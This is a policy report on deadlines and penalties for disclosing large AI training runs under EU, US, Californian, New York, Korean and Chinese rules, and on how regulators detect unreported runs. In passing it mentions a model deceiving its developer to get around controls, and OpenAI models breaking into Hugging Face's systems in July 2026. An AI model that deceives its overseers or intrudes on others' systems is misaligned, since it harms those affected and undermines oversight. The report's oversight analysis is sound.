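# Deadlines and Penalties for Making AI Developers Disclose Training Runs

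## What it means to disclose a training run

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model from data. The largest runs occupy thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and only a handful of companies can afford one. Before a run starts, the company knows how big it will be, where it will take place and what it is for, but a government knows none of this unless somebody tells it. Belfield (2024) recounts in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that, until recently, governments heard of the newest models only when a company announced them or chose to give warning beforehand.

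Disclosure means giving a government information about a training run, whether or not the public sees it. The European Union and some American states now require developers of the largest models to provide some form of this information. The timing matters about as much as the content, because a government has fewer options the closer a model is to release.

### How big a run is

A model is a large collection of numbers (its parameters, or weights), and training adjusts them step by step to improve the model's output. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, measure a run by its training compute, the total number of operations a computer performs to train the model. The usual unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. FLOP per second, which is easily confused with it, measures a chip's speed. An Nvidia A100, released in 2020, performs at most 312 trillion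 FLOP per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at that speed. A run's training compute is the total across all its chips.

For language models there is a shortcut that requires no knowledge of the chips at all:

C = 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) the model processes in training. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Running a token forward through the model takes about two, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which calculates how to adjust each parameter, takes about four more. For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, N should count only the active ones.

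For a model with 200 billion active parameters and 20 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. If the developer uses 20,000 chips, each at an effective 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, they perform 8 × 10^18 FLOP per second in total, and the run takes 3 million seconds, or about 35 days. It passes 10^25 FLOP, the level at which EU law presumes that a model carries "systemic risk", after about 14.5 days.

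We call this the example run. Its figures are illustrative and don't describe a real model, but they are plausible. Belfield puts GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Heim and Koessler report that training compute has grown about fourfold a year. If that growth has continued, the largest runs of 2026 are far bigger than GPT-4's.

The number of days is much less fixed than the number of FLOP, because it depends on how many chips the developer uses and how efficiently they run. The example assumes that its chips reach about 40% of their peak speed, based on the 989 trillion FLOP per second that the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give for the H100, a newer Nvidia chip. The Commission, which enforces the EU's AI Act against developers of such models, assumes 50% in its own calculations. At that rate the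 same run takes 28 days. With 40,000 chips instead of 20,000, and no loss of efficiency, the original 35 days become about 17. A developer with twice as many chips can therefore train the same model and leave everybody else half the time to react.

A compute threshold is the number of FLOP above which a legal duty applies to a training run or model. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that compute is a crude proxy for danger, since some very large models may be harmless and some smaller ones may be harmful. But compute is useful because a developer can estimate it before training, when there is no model to test. They therefore recommend using thresholds as a first filter to identify which models regulators should look at, and choosing precautions after examining the model more closely.

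Other writers want thresholds to trigger more than disclosure. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for verifying or enforcing international AI agreements, four of which specify thresholds. Two of the four would prohibit the example run, with ceilings of 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. The other two would require licensing or monitoring from 10^25 FLOP and prohibit only runs above 10^27 FLOP.

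### From plan to release

Before a run of this size, the developer experiments on smaller models, decides how large the final model will be, gathers the data and reserves 20,000 chips for five weeks. The European Commission therefore expects developers to estimate the compute before the run starts, to within 30%. For the example run, the estimate would fall between 1.7 × 10^25 and 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so the developer knows in advance that the compute will exceed 10^25 FLOP.

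A report made at the planning stage can give the run's expected compute, dates and site, the protections against theft, and the plans for safety tests, but not test results. A government has more room to act at this stage than it will later. Officials can press for better security before there is a model to steal, and they can arrange for people to test it. Belfield would go further and require developers to submit a risk assessment before a frontier run, and perhaps eventually to seek approval for it, as is required for rocket launches and certain high-risk biological experiments. Without the legal power to withhold approval, a government that learns of a planned run can prepare for it and try to persuade the developer to change it, but can't block it.

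Pretraining comes next, the long stage in which the model is trained on most of its data. The developer saves copies of the parameters along the way, and each copy is a working model of sorts that could be tested or stolen. A report at this stage can include the compute used so far and early test results. A government can still inspect the data centre's security, ask for tests on the saved copies or, if the law allows it, order a halt. Belfield thinks that a run should stop if its developer skipped the advance notice. When the example run passes 10^25 FLOP, it is 42% complete and has 20 days left, so a notice sent three weeks later would arrive after the run had ended.

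After pretraining, the developer fine-tunes the model on selected examples and applies reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program or a person scores the attempts, and training reinforces whatever scored well. This further training used to take little compute. Heim and Koessler put fine-tuning at around 1% of pretraining compute, and at 14% in the largest case they knew of. Reinforcement learning compute has since grown quickly. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) gives a figure of 3.75% of pretraining compute for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese reasoning model, and reports a more than tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute between OpenAI's o1 and its successor o3.

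Reinforcement learning's share of compute may grow further. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) fits a scaling law to experiments with small models and finds that the best share of total compute for reinforcement learning rises from about 20% to 28% as models grow from 50 million to 680 million parameters. It is unknown whether this holds for a model about 300 times larger. The example run's 35 days assume, for simplicity, that training after pretraining takes no time. On the same chips at the same effective speed, reinforcement learning would add 31 hours at 3.75% of pretraining compute, or nearly two weeks at 28% of total compute.

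The stages of training after pretraining also matter for the content of a report. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), recent gains in capability have come increasingly from these stages and from extra computing when the model is used. Tests on a model fresh from pretraining can therefore miss abilities that appear a few weeks later, so a government that received an early notice will still need a second, fuller account. At that point it can ask for more tests, or for changes to the training, before anybody depends on the model.

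The first people to depend on a new model usually work for its developer. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) cites evidence that companies use their models internally, sometimes for a long time before release, and argues that they may have reasons never to release the most advanced ones. One of the most valuable internal uses is research on the next model. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno et al., 2026) observes that such use faces little outside oversight, and proposes that developers disclose what the internal model can do, how staff use it, which safeguards apply and who is responsible for it. A proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation would make American companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, October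 2026). *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) points out that existing EU law may also apply to models kept in-house.

A government that learns of a model during internal deployment can ask the company to limit its use or let outsiders test it, but it cannot undo the work the model has already done. If staff have spent two months using the model to write code for its successor, the developer will have gained much of the benefit before any official knew the model existed.

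On release, customers get access to the model, either through the developer's servers or by downloading the weights. By then the developer could report practically everything, including full test results. If the model runs on the developer's servers, a government may still be able to intervene. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the European Commission has had the power to restrict access to a model since 2 August 2026. It is too late to intervene when the weights are downloadable, because nobody can recall them.

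A report that arrives this late is still useful, though it does nothing to protect anyone from the model it describes. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) supports reporting partly so that policymakers can write better rules and developers can learn from one another's failures, and information a few months old serves those purposes fairly well.

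A notice filed before training tells regulators little about the model. They can't tell from a compute estimate of 2.4 × 10^25 whether it will help somebody build a weapon. The *International AI Safety Report* describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may choose useless or harmful measures, while those that wait for proof may leave people exposed. Early notice doesn't remove this dilemma, but it gives officials several weeks to find out more. It also takes the developer little extra work, since the company needs the same estimate to book its chips.

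### Notifications, reports and requests

A notification is a short first notice that a run or model above the threshold exists or is planned. Under the Commission's guidelines, the developer mainly has to report the estimated compute, to two significant figures, and explain how it arrived at that estimate. One page would be enough for the example run.

A full report takes far more work. The one Kolt and colleagues outline covers current and upcoming runs, including the architecture, how data is collected and filtered, and the training objectives. It also covers safety tests, accidents and near misses, and measures against misuse. They would send the training details only to governments, because these are commercially sensitive, and share the material on risks and safeguards with independent experts and with other developers who contribute their own reports.

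Publication, unlike reporting to a regulator, makes information available to everyone, typically in a system card, the document that developers often issue alongside a new model. Charnock and colleagues intend their list for both system cards and the private periodic reports that regulators receive. A developer may meet every reporting duty while the public sees nothing, or may publish a long system card on release day while a notification to the government is two months overdue.

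Duties also differ in who acts first. Under a standing duty, the developer must report whenever a certain event occurs, such as planning a run or crossing a threshold, without being asked. Under a request for information, a regulator writes to a particular developer and demands specific documents or answers by a set date. Requests are easier to enforce because both sides know the date and the regulator will notice if nothing comes. But a regulator that has never heard of the example run can't ask the developer about it, so early notice requires a standing duty. When a developer ignores a standing duty, however, nothing alerts the regulator. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the American, European and British approaches all rely on compute figures from developers, with no independent technical means of checking that they have disclosed every relevant run.

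Developers can benefit from delaying disclosure, so they need a reason to report on time. They have an incentive to keep important information proprietary, as the *International AI Safety Report* notes, and competition pushes them to put speed ahead of managing risk. Giving notice in the planning stage may bring questions, requests for tests or demands for better security, any of which could delay a run that ties up 20,000 chips. A developer that waits until day 35 will have a finished model before officials hear about it.

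## When the law requires a report

Of the laws discussed below, only the European Union's AI Act can make a developer tell a government about a training run before the run ends. The United States began creating a similar duty in October 2023 but dropped it less than fifteen months later. California and New York regulate many of the same companies, but their deadlines are based on releases, incidents and fixed dates.

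### The EU's two-week clock

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on developers of general-purpose AI models (those that can do many different tasks) with systemic risk. In the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model qualifies if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Elsewhere the Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Nobody can measure a model's capabilities before it exists, so Article 51 also presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP in total.

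The Digital Omnibus, the package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, left that number in place, but it may still change. Article 51 requires the European Commission to adjust the threshold when technical progress makes this necessary, and the Commission describes the threshold as "currently under review". If the Commission raised it to 10^26, the presumption would no longer cover the example run.

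The European Commission's text of the next article, *Article 52*, requires the developer to notify the Commission "without delay and in any event within two weeks". A developer that has the figures ready on the first day therefore has no obvious excuse for taking the full two weeks. The two weeks can start either when the model meets the requirement or when "it becomes known that it will be met".

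The choice between them greatly changes the deadline for the example run. The run passes 10^25 FLOP after about 14.5 days, so if notice is due two weeks after that, the deadline is day 28 of 35. If the clock instead starts when the developer reserves its chips, say, eight weeks before training, notice is due six weeks before training begins. Using more chips makes a notice counted from the crossing less useful, because it shortens the run but not the two-week deadline.

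| What starts the two weeks | Notice due, 20,000 chips (35-day run) | Notice due, 40,000 chips (17-day run) |
|---|---|---|
| Reserving the chips eight weeks before the start | Six weeks before the start | Six weeks before the start |
| Finishing the compute estimate the day before the start | Day 13 | Day 13 |
| Passing 10^25 FLOP | Day 28 | Day 21, about four days after the run has ended |

If the notice period starts when a run crosses the threshold, a run of 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP that takes less than 24 days can finish before its notice is due. Larger runs are more likely to be reported before they finish. A run of 10^27 FLOP that lasts 100 days crosses the threshold on its first day, so the Commission would hear of it by day 15.

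The European Commission's guidelines use the earlier starting point. They rely on recital 112, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, which says developers can know before training ends whether a model will pass the threshold, because training takes considerable planning and an upfront allocation of compute. Since planning and allocation come before the large pretraining run, the Commission concludes that developers should estimate their total compute before starting it. If the estimate is above 10^25, the two weeks begin. A developer that follows this advice but leaves the estimate to the last possible day must still give notice by about day 14, just before the example run crosses the threshold.

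A developer could object that planning a run doesn't mean knowing the model will meet the requirement, because companies cancel runs, shrink them, or give the reserved chips to another project. The wording in the Act is "becomes known", but the Commission sets a lower bar, asking for notice once a developer can reasonably foresee that the model is reasonably likely to meet the requirement. The Commission acknowledges that its guidelines don't bind developers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the Act means.

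Still, the Commission's reading is stronger. If a developer could always wait until the run crossed the threshold, the words "will be met" would have no effect. The objection has more force against counting the deadline from the reservation of chips, because a reservation alone doesn't fix the size of a model, whereas an estimate does, or nearly does. But outsiders would struggle to check the date of the estimate, which is in the company's own planning documents. With good enough data on the chips, they could at least work out roughly when the run crossed 10^25.

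### What counts towards 10^25

Some developers will estimate a total just below the threshold. The Commission allows a 30% margin, so an estimate of 9 × 10^24 FLOP is compatible with a true figure of nearly 1.2 × 10^25. Such a developer does not have to give notice at the start, but it must track its actual and expected compute during and after training, and notify once it knows that the total has passed or will pass the threshold.

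The European Commission asks developers to add up, as a general rule, all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, including compute used after pretraining. Suppose pretraining takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP and reinforcement learning adds 1.5 × 10^24. The total passes 10^25 only during reinforcement learning, when a working version of the model may have existed for weeks. If the developer planned the reinforcement learning from the outset, it should have included that compute in its first estimate. If it added the extra training later, the reporting period also starts later.

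The compute used to generate synthetic data, which is training examples written by another model, also counts if the data isn't publicly accessible. A developer that generates 100 examples and keeps the best ten must count the compute for all 100. Developers may leave out the compute for safety tests, failed experiments and training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers in reinforcement learning. When they train a smaller model to imitate a larger "parent" model, a method called distillation, they may also leave out the compute that went into the parent. A small model can therefore get much of its ability from a run of 10^26 FLOP that isn't included in its own total.

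Compute is also, for now, the only trigger for notifying the Commission of a new model. Article 52 refers to high-impact capabilities in general, but the Commission's position is that, until it adopts further criteria, a developer needs to notify it only when a model meets the compute threshold or results from a large enough modification of a model that already counts as high-impact. A model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP would need no notice, even if it turned out to be remarkably capable. The Commission would have to find and designate it, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel.

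A company that builds on somebody else's model becomes responsible for the modified model if its own training uses more than a third of the original compute, which for the example run means more than 8 × 10^24 FLOP. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the Commission instead uses a third of the systemic-risk threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The Commission concedes that few modifications are this large. When the original developer trains its own model further, the Commission treats the result as the same model, so a reinforcement-learning stage two months after pretraining doesn't by itself create a new duty to notify.

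### Sending the notice, and failing to send it

Developers send the notice to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them, through a secure platform called EU SEND. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page lists other documents that developers submit through the platform, including reports of serious incidents and, under the voluntary Code of Practice for such models, the developer's safety framework and a report on the model. Because the notice is so short, the Commission can learn about risks only from these later documents or from its own requests.

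A developer may use the notice to argue that its model, although above the threshold, exceptionally poses no systemic risk. It must prove this with evidence such as benchmark results or, if training isn't finished, forecasts of them. Promising good safeguards isn't enough, because the Commission regards a model with well-managed systemic risks as one that still has them. The developer's duties continue while the Commission considers the arguments, and end only when the Commission accepts them and notifies the developer.

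If a developer sends no notice and the Commission learns of the model some other way, the Commission may designate the model itself. On the Commission's reading, the duties then apply from when the model met the original condition, not from when it was designated. A developer that failed to give notice for three months would also have been in breach of its other duties during those months, and could be fined for the missing notice. Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets. That list covers models the Commission has classified, so it can't replace an early notice to officials.

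The duties began on 2 August 2025. Developers had until 16 August to notify the Commission if they had trained, were training or planned to train a model above the threshold and meant to market it after 2 August. For models already on the market before 2 August 2025, the deadline for complying with the Act as a whole is 2 August 2027. The Commission could not enforce any of these duties until 2 August 2026, so for a year developers could not be fined for missing the notification deadline. In its *General FAQ* page, the European Commission promised to treat signatories of the Code of Practice as acting in good faith during that year if they didn't fully implement their commitments immediately.

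### Models that never reach the market

All of this assumes that the developer intends to put the model on the European market. The duties fall on the provider, which the AI Act defines as anyone who develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market, whether they are based in the EU or elsewhere. But the definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A company that trains a 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP model and keeps it in-house might therefore conclude that it has no duties under the Act.

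A model used only internally can still count as placed on the market. The European Commission's examples include internal use in processes without which the developer couldn't supply its customers, and in processes that affect the rights of people in the Union. If a bank's customers in Paris depend on a service that runs on an unreleased model, the developer isn't exempt just because those customers never chat with the model.

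Research on the next model is much harder to fit into that example. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, examines four readings of Article 2 under which the Act would apply to internally deployed models, and tests them against the likely objections. One objection is based on the Act's wording. For complete AI systems, such as a model together with its interface and tools, the Act mentions both placing them on the market and "putting into service", which includes a company's own use in the Union. For general-purpose models, the relevant clause mentions only placing on the market.

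The memorandum published by Apollo Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI models, answers that advanced companies rarely use a bare model and instead build it into a system with permissions and tools. Under Recital 97, a company's model should count as placed on the market when the company integrates it into its own system and puts that system into service. Internal use of the system would then bring the model under the Act.

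This works reasonably well for a company whose staff use the system in Dublin or Paris, but less well when all the staff who use it are in San Francisco, because own use has to take place in the Union. Article 2(6) also exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development, and Article 2(8) exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market or enters service. A model used only for experiments may well qualify under Article 2(6), but one that staff also use to write code for a commercial product doesn't have research as its sole purpose.

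Read strictly, Article 2(8) would exempt every training run until the model's release, because training is development before marketing. It would then be impossible to require notice before training ends, yet such notice is plainly expected under Recital 112. The sensible way to reconcile the two is to look at the developer's intent, and the Commission does roughly this when it asks for notice from companies training a model "with a view to" marketing it. But intent can change, so a developer could train a model for internal research, decide four months later to sell access to it, and give notice only then. The government would have had no notice during the whole planning and training period, and no breach it could prove.

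The question became more practical in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Andrš notes that, according to OpenAI's technical report, a research model that existed only inside OpenAI had the broadest confirmed role in the incident. Her warning that the Act may cover such models is fair under the current texts. The case for coverage is strong where an unreleased model supports a product for European customers, arguable where employees in the EU use it in a system of their own, and weak where a laboratory outside the EU uses it only for research.

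### The American attempt of 2023–2025

The American scheme avoided this difficulty because its reporting requirement applied to training itself. On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general models that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons. The order set an interim threshold of 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure, and one of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

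Congress had passed no law on AI reporting, so the order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president prepare American industry to supply the national defence. It also lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", including to study what industry can do. Presidents had delegated this power to the Department of Commerce, which passed it to its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), better known for export controls.

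BIS justified using the statute in a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024). It argued that makers of military vehicles, signals equipment and cybersecurity software already use AI and will need the most capable models to stay competitive. The government therefore needs to know who is developing such models, whether they are reliable and whether somebody could sabotage them. BIS added that the government must also prepare for adversaries who use the models to build weapons. This last point brought test results on biological weapons, hacking and self-replication under a statute about industrial supply. That is an indirect way to require safety reporting, but the statute's text is broad, and the scheme ended before any court had ruled on it.

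The 90 days ran out on 28 January 2024. Two days earlier, BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. It later reported collecting information through the survey, so at least some companies must have answered. BIS didn't name them or disclose what they answered, and it didn't say whether any company had refused. The Defense Production Act treats such submissions as confidential. No company is publicly known to have refused, but this is weak evidence that all of them complied, because a refusal could also have been kept confidential.

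To collect information regularly rather than through a one-time survey, BIS released the proposed rule on 9 September 2024, according to Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* (2024). A company would have to notify BIS if it carried out a training run of more than 10^26 operations or planned one within six months. Notices would be due on 15 April, 15 July, 15 October and 15 January. The requirement would apply whether the company meant to release the model, use it internally or delete it. The definition of training would include fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

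The first notice could be short. BIS would reply with questions, and the company would have 30 calendar days to answer them. The questions would cover the following:

- current and planned training, and the protection of the training process against attack
- who owned and held the model weights, and how they secured them
- results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model fail or do harm
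- anything else that bore on safety, reliability or national security

If a notice or an answer was incomplete, the company would have 14 days to correct it, and BIS could keep sending it back. The company would have seven days to answer clarifying questions, though for these it could ask for an extension. After its last reportable activity, a company would have to confirm for seven more quarters that it had nothing to report.

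The example run is too small for this scheme, but a run five times larger, using 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips, would be covered and would still take 35 days. If training were due to start on 1 June and the developer had planned it in March, it would have to give notice by 15 April, 47 days ahead. BIS could send its questions at once and have answers by the middle of May. If the developer instead decided on the run on 20 April, its next notice would be due on 15 July, nine days after the run had ended. The quarterly calendar made compliance easy to schedule, but it let a company plan and complete a month-long run between two reporting dates. In practice, the six-month horizon would cover most runs of this size, since few companies book 100,000 chips at six weeks' notice.

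The proposal would also have required a company to report any computing cluster it acquired with a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations per second and fast enough connections between its machines. Reaching that peak takes about 101,000 of the Nvidia H100 chips in the earlier example. Running at 40% of its peak, such a cluster performs 10^26 operations in 29 days. So the government would have known about many of the machines capable of a reportable run, even if no one had yet reported the run itself.

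BIS expected these requirements to apply to between zero and 15 companies and to take them 5,000 hours a year in total. For 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or two months of one person's work, which would cost very little compared with training at this scale. The comment period closed on 11 October 2024, and BIS had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. The revocation removed the instruction to use the Defense Production Act but left the Act itself unchanged. The quarterly reports never began.

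### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It adopts the American threshold of 10^26 operations and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards it. A company comes under the law as soon as it starts training a model that it intends to take past the threshold, but starting the run doesn't oblige it to notify anybody.

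A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it makes a new model available to others. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and must publish any material change to it within 30 days. Outsiders might learn something before release only from the framework, which describes the company's general practice rather than a particular training run.

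SB 53 does require some reporting on unreleased models. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses and communicates, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. These summaries could alert the state to a powerful model months before the public hears of it. But the requirement depends on a risk assessment, not the size of a training run, and a company usually can't use a model internally until it has been trained.

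Developers must report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days of discovering them. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. These reports can reveal a model before its release, for example if it deceives its developer to get around controls and this materially increases catastrophic risk, but a training run without a critical safety incident would remain unreported.

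New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Hochul signed in December 2025, closely resembles California's law after amendments. It applies from 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, where California usually allows 15 days. Both deadlines start from an incident, so neither law would require the developer to report the enlarged example run on the day it began or ended.

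### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, also uses a compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP, which is one of several criteria in its enforcement decree. Operators of AI systems that meet these criteria must identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. Officials therefore learn how operators manage the risks of the largest systems, but they do not get advance notice of a training run.

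China's rules apply to services. Under the 2023 interim measures on generative AI, a provider whose public service could influence opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment and file details of its algorithm. The underlying rules on algorithms require the provider to file within ten working days of starting the service. The rules have no compute threshold, and the measures exempt organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A laboratory there could complete the example run and use the model internally without having to file.

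| Law and status | Trigger | Threshold | Deadline | Recipient | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 52; enforceable since August 2026 | Model meets the requirement, or it becomes known that it will | More than 10^25 FLOP | Without delay, two weeks at most | Commission (AI Office) | Compute estimate and method |
| US proposed rule; never in force | Training run under way or planned within six months | More than 10^26 operations | Four fixed dates a year; 30 days for answers | BIS | Short notice, then training plans, security and test results |
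| California SB 53; in force | Release of a new model | More than 10^26 operations | Before or at release | Public | Transparency report |
| California SB 53; in force | Assessment of risk from internal use | As above, and revenue above $500 million | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses | Office of Emergency Services | Summary of the assessment |
| California SB 53; in force | Critical safety incident | More than 10^26 operations | 15 days; 24 hours if danger is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; an appropriate authority if danger is imminent | Description of the incident |
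| New York RAISE Act; from January 2027 | Safety incident | More than 10^26 operations | 72 hours | State government | Description of the incident |
| South Korea AI Basic Act; in force | Operating a system that meets the criteria | 10^26 FLOP, with other criteria | No clock from the start of training | Ministry of Science and ICT | Results of risk management |
| China, rules on algorithms and generative AI; in force | Public service that could influence opinion | None in compute | Ten working days from start of service | Cyberspace regulator | Algorithm filing |

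## How a government learns that a report is missing

If the developer of the example run sends no notice, nothing alerts the AI Office when the deadline passes. Somebody else has to tell the office that the run exists, preferably before the run's 35 days are over. If that is unlikely, the developer has less reason to fear a fine.

### Finding the chips

A developer has to buy or rent 20,000 advanced chips, and somebody has to house, power and cool them. These steps leave traces outside the company, often well before training starts.

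A government can start with records of chip sales. Many steps in making advanced chips depend on between one and three companies worldwide, according to Belfield, who proposes giving every such chip a unique number, recording it in a registry and checking the entries with random audits. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) discusses a registry in which owners would have to report possessing, transferring and scrapping chips. It also describes how a server at a known location could check where a chip is by sending it a coded question and timing the answer. Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick answer means the chip must be nearby.

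Officials could use a chip registry to see months ahead that a company owns enough chips for a large training run, but not whether the company plans one. If the developer rents its chips, the registry would list the cloud company as the owner.

Cloud companies could fill that gap. *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes licensing the most advanced models much as American regulators certify aircraft, recommends "know your customer" rules like those banks follow to prevent money laundering. The cloud company would verify who was renting its chips, and a developer would need a licence to rent enough for a run near the threshold. This would stop a developer from splitting a model's training between two orders. If the developer of the example run reserved its chips eight weeks before training, the provider would have a record of the order from that date. The provider would know how many chips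 the customer had rented and for how long, but not necessarily what they were computing.

Outsiders can detect large data centres without anyone's cooperation. Rahman considers frontier-scale data centres impossible to hide, because they use so much land and electricity that outsiders can follow them through satellite images and power-grid data. Satellites can detect a large site during construction, long before any training there. But the example run is small for such a site. If each chip, with its share of the servers and cooling, draws 1.4 kilowatts, the run needs 28 megawatts. Belfield expects the largest run possible in 2030 to need 5 gigawatts, nearly 180 times as much.

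### Connecting the chips to a run

Finding a cluster is much easier than finding out what it is being used for. At the speed assumed for the example run, 100,000 chips can perform about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP in a year, enough for 52 such runs. But the chips could instead spend the whole year answering customers' questions, and a satellite image of the building would look the same.

Belfield suggests that auditors of the largest data centres receive detailed, anonymised reports on how the operators use their chips. In one version, the auditor sends coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with an unreported training run. The auditor learns only whether the chip is in use, which protects the company's secrets but doesn't show whether the chip is training a model or serving customers.

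Fuller records could help distinguish training from serving customers. Pretraining keeps thousands of chips exchanging data for weeks, whereas customer demand rises and falls over the day. Reinforcement learning is harder to identify because the model spends much of that stage producing answers, as it does for customers.

An inspector who could read the operator's job records would have a good chance of identifying the run. Belfield sees inspections as a later step, in which officials would compare what they find with the usage reports. But inspectors would have to pick the right site at the right time, and they would have only 35 days to catch the example run in progress, or 17 if the developer used twice as many chips.

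### Employees and outside testers

The people who plan a training run know its size and start date before anyone else does. *Certified Safe* uses Volkswagen as an example of the value of such insiders. The company had fitted 11 million vehicles with devices that reduced emissions during laboratory tests but not in normal driving. It gave regulators false, technical-sounding explanations for the discrepancy until August 2015, when an employee defied his supervisors' instructions and told the regulators about the devices.

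An engineer who wants to report a missing notice has an easier task than that employee. The AI Office knows which notices it has received, so the engineer only has to tell it that the run exists. But few people will risk their careers to report a late form. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for a "right to warn" about safety concerns. *Certified Safe* recommends legal protection and rewards for people who report. It cites the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which awarded whistleblowers more than $500 million in 2021.

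Article 87 of the AI Act applies the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act. California's SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents for reporting a violation of that law or a serious danger to the public. An engineer in San Francisco who tells the European Commission about a missing notice may not be covered by either. The directive works through the national laws of EU countries, which offer little help against a Californian employer, and a breach of Article 52 isn't a violation of SB 53.

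Outside evaluators could also notice an unreported model. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commissioner responsible for the AI Act, says that developers of very capable models must have external experts test them. These experts need a model to test, so the earliest they can learn of a run is partway through it, when they test a saved copy.

Their access is usually narrow as well. The Future of Life Institute (2026) reports that external evaluators typically send a model questions through an interface and can't examine its internal workings. It cites METR, an organisation that tests advanced models, which noted in its preliminary evaluation of OpenAI's o3 that it had limited access to information important for interpreting the results. An evaluator with such access can judge what the model does, but can't measure how much compute was used to train it and may not know about the company's other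 models.

Evaluators who worked inside the company, with access to its staff and training records, would have a much better chance of discovering an unreported run. *Certified Safe* proposes giving the regulator full access to the trained model and the authority to inspect training and testing sites. It warns that a company could still show officials one model and deploy another.

### Working backwards from a finished model

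Once a model is on the market, outsiders can estimate the compute used to train it. Rahman, for example, uses an estimate of 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-5 from the research organisation Epoch AI. If analysts know how many parameters a model has and how many tokens it was trained on, they can multiply the two numbers together and then by six (the 6ND formula). Otherwise, they can compare the model's performance with that of models whose compute is known.

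Comparing a new model with older ones becomes a less reliable way to estimate its training compute as training methods improve. Rahman cites an estimate that pretraining becomes three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a new model that performs as well as a year-old model trained with 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP might have needed only 8 × 10^24, which is below the European threshold. Good performance therefore gives the AI Office a reason to ask the developer about its compute, but doesn't prove that the developer should have sent a notice. The comparison also comes too late to affect the run, and outsiders can't make it if the company keeps the model in-house.

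### Whether a large run can stay hidden

Writers who favour approval regulation, in which a developer needs a regulator's permission to train or release a model, have argued that a large unreported run would be hard to hide. *Certified Safe* calls detecting such runs a "shallow" problem, meaning one that poses no significant barrier to approval regulation. It argues that only a few data centres can train the largest models, and that their operators already had to report their location and capacity to the US government. It adds that cloud companies could check their customers, auditors could visit the largest sites, and the enormous cost of training would deter most companies anyway.

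*Certified Safe* raises more concern about what happens after training. A company could go through a fully supervised run, then secretly copy the model and let its engineers use it. The paper calls this kind of unsanctioned deployment a "deep" problem that needs significant further work before approval regulation can succeed.

One of the main supports for the argument about training was the duty to report data centres, which ended when Executive Order 14110 was revoked. The customer checks and audits were only proposals. The scarcity and cost of the machines still give the argument considerable support. Belfield thinks governments could concentrate on the five to ten largest companies, which is few enough for a regulator to write to each one and ask about unreported training runs.

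Customer checks don't help when the developer owns its data centre, because no separate company is renting out the chips. The site might be in a government register, but the developer would write the usage reports. An independent auditor would have to check those reports, or the chips would need built-in features that report their use and that the owner can't alter.

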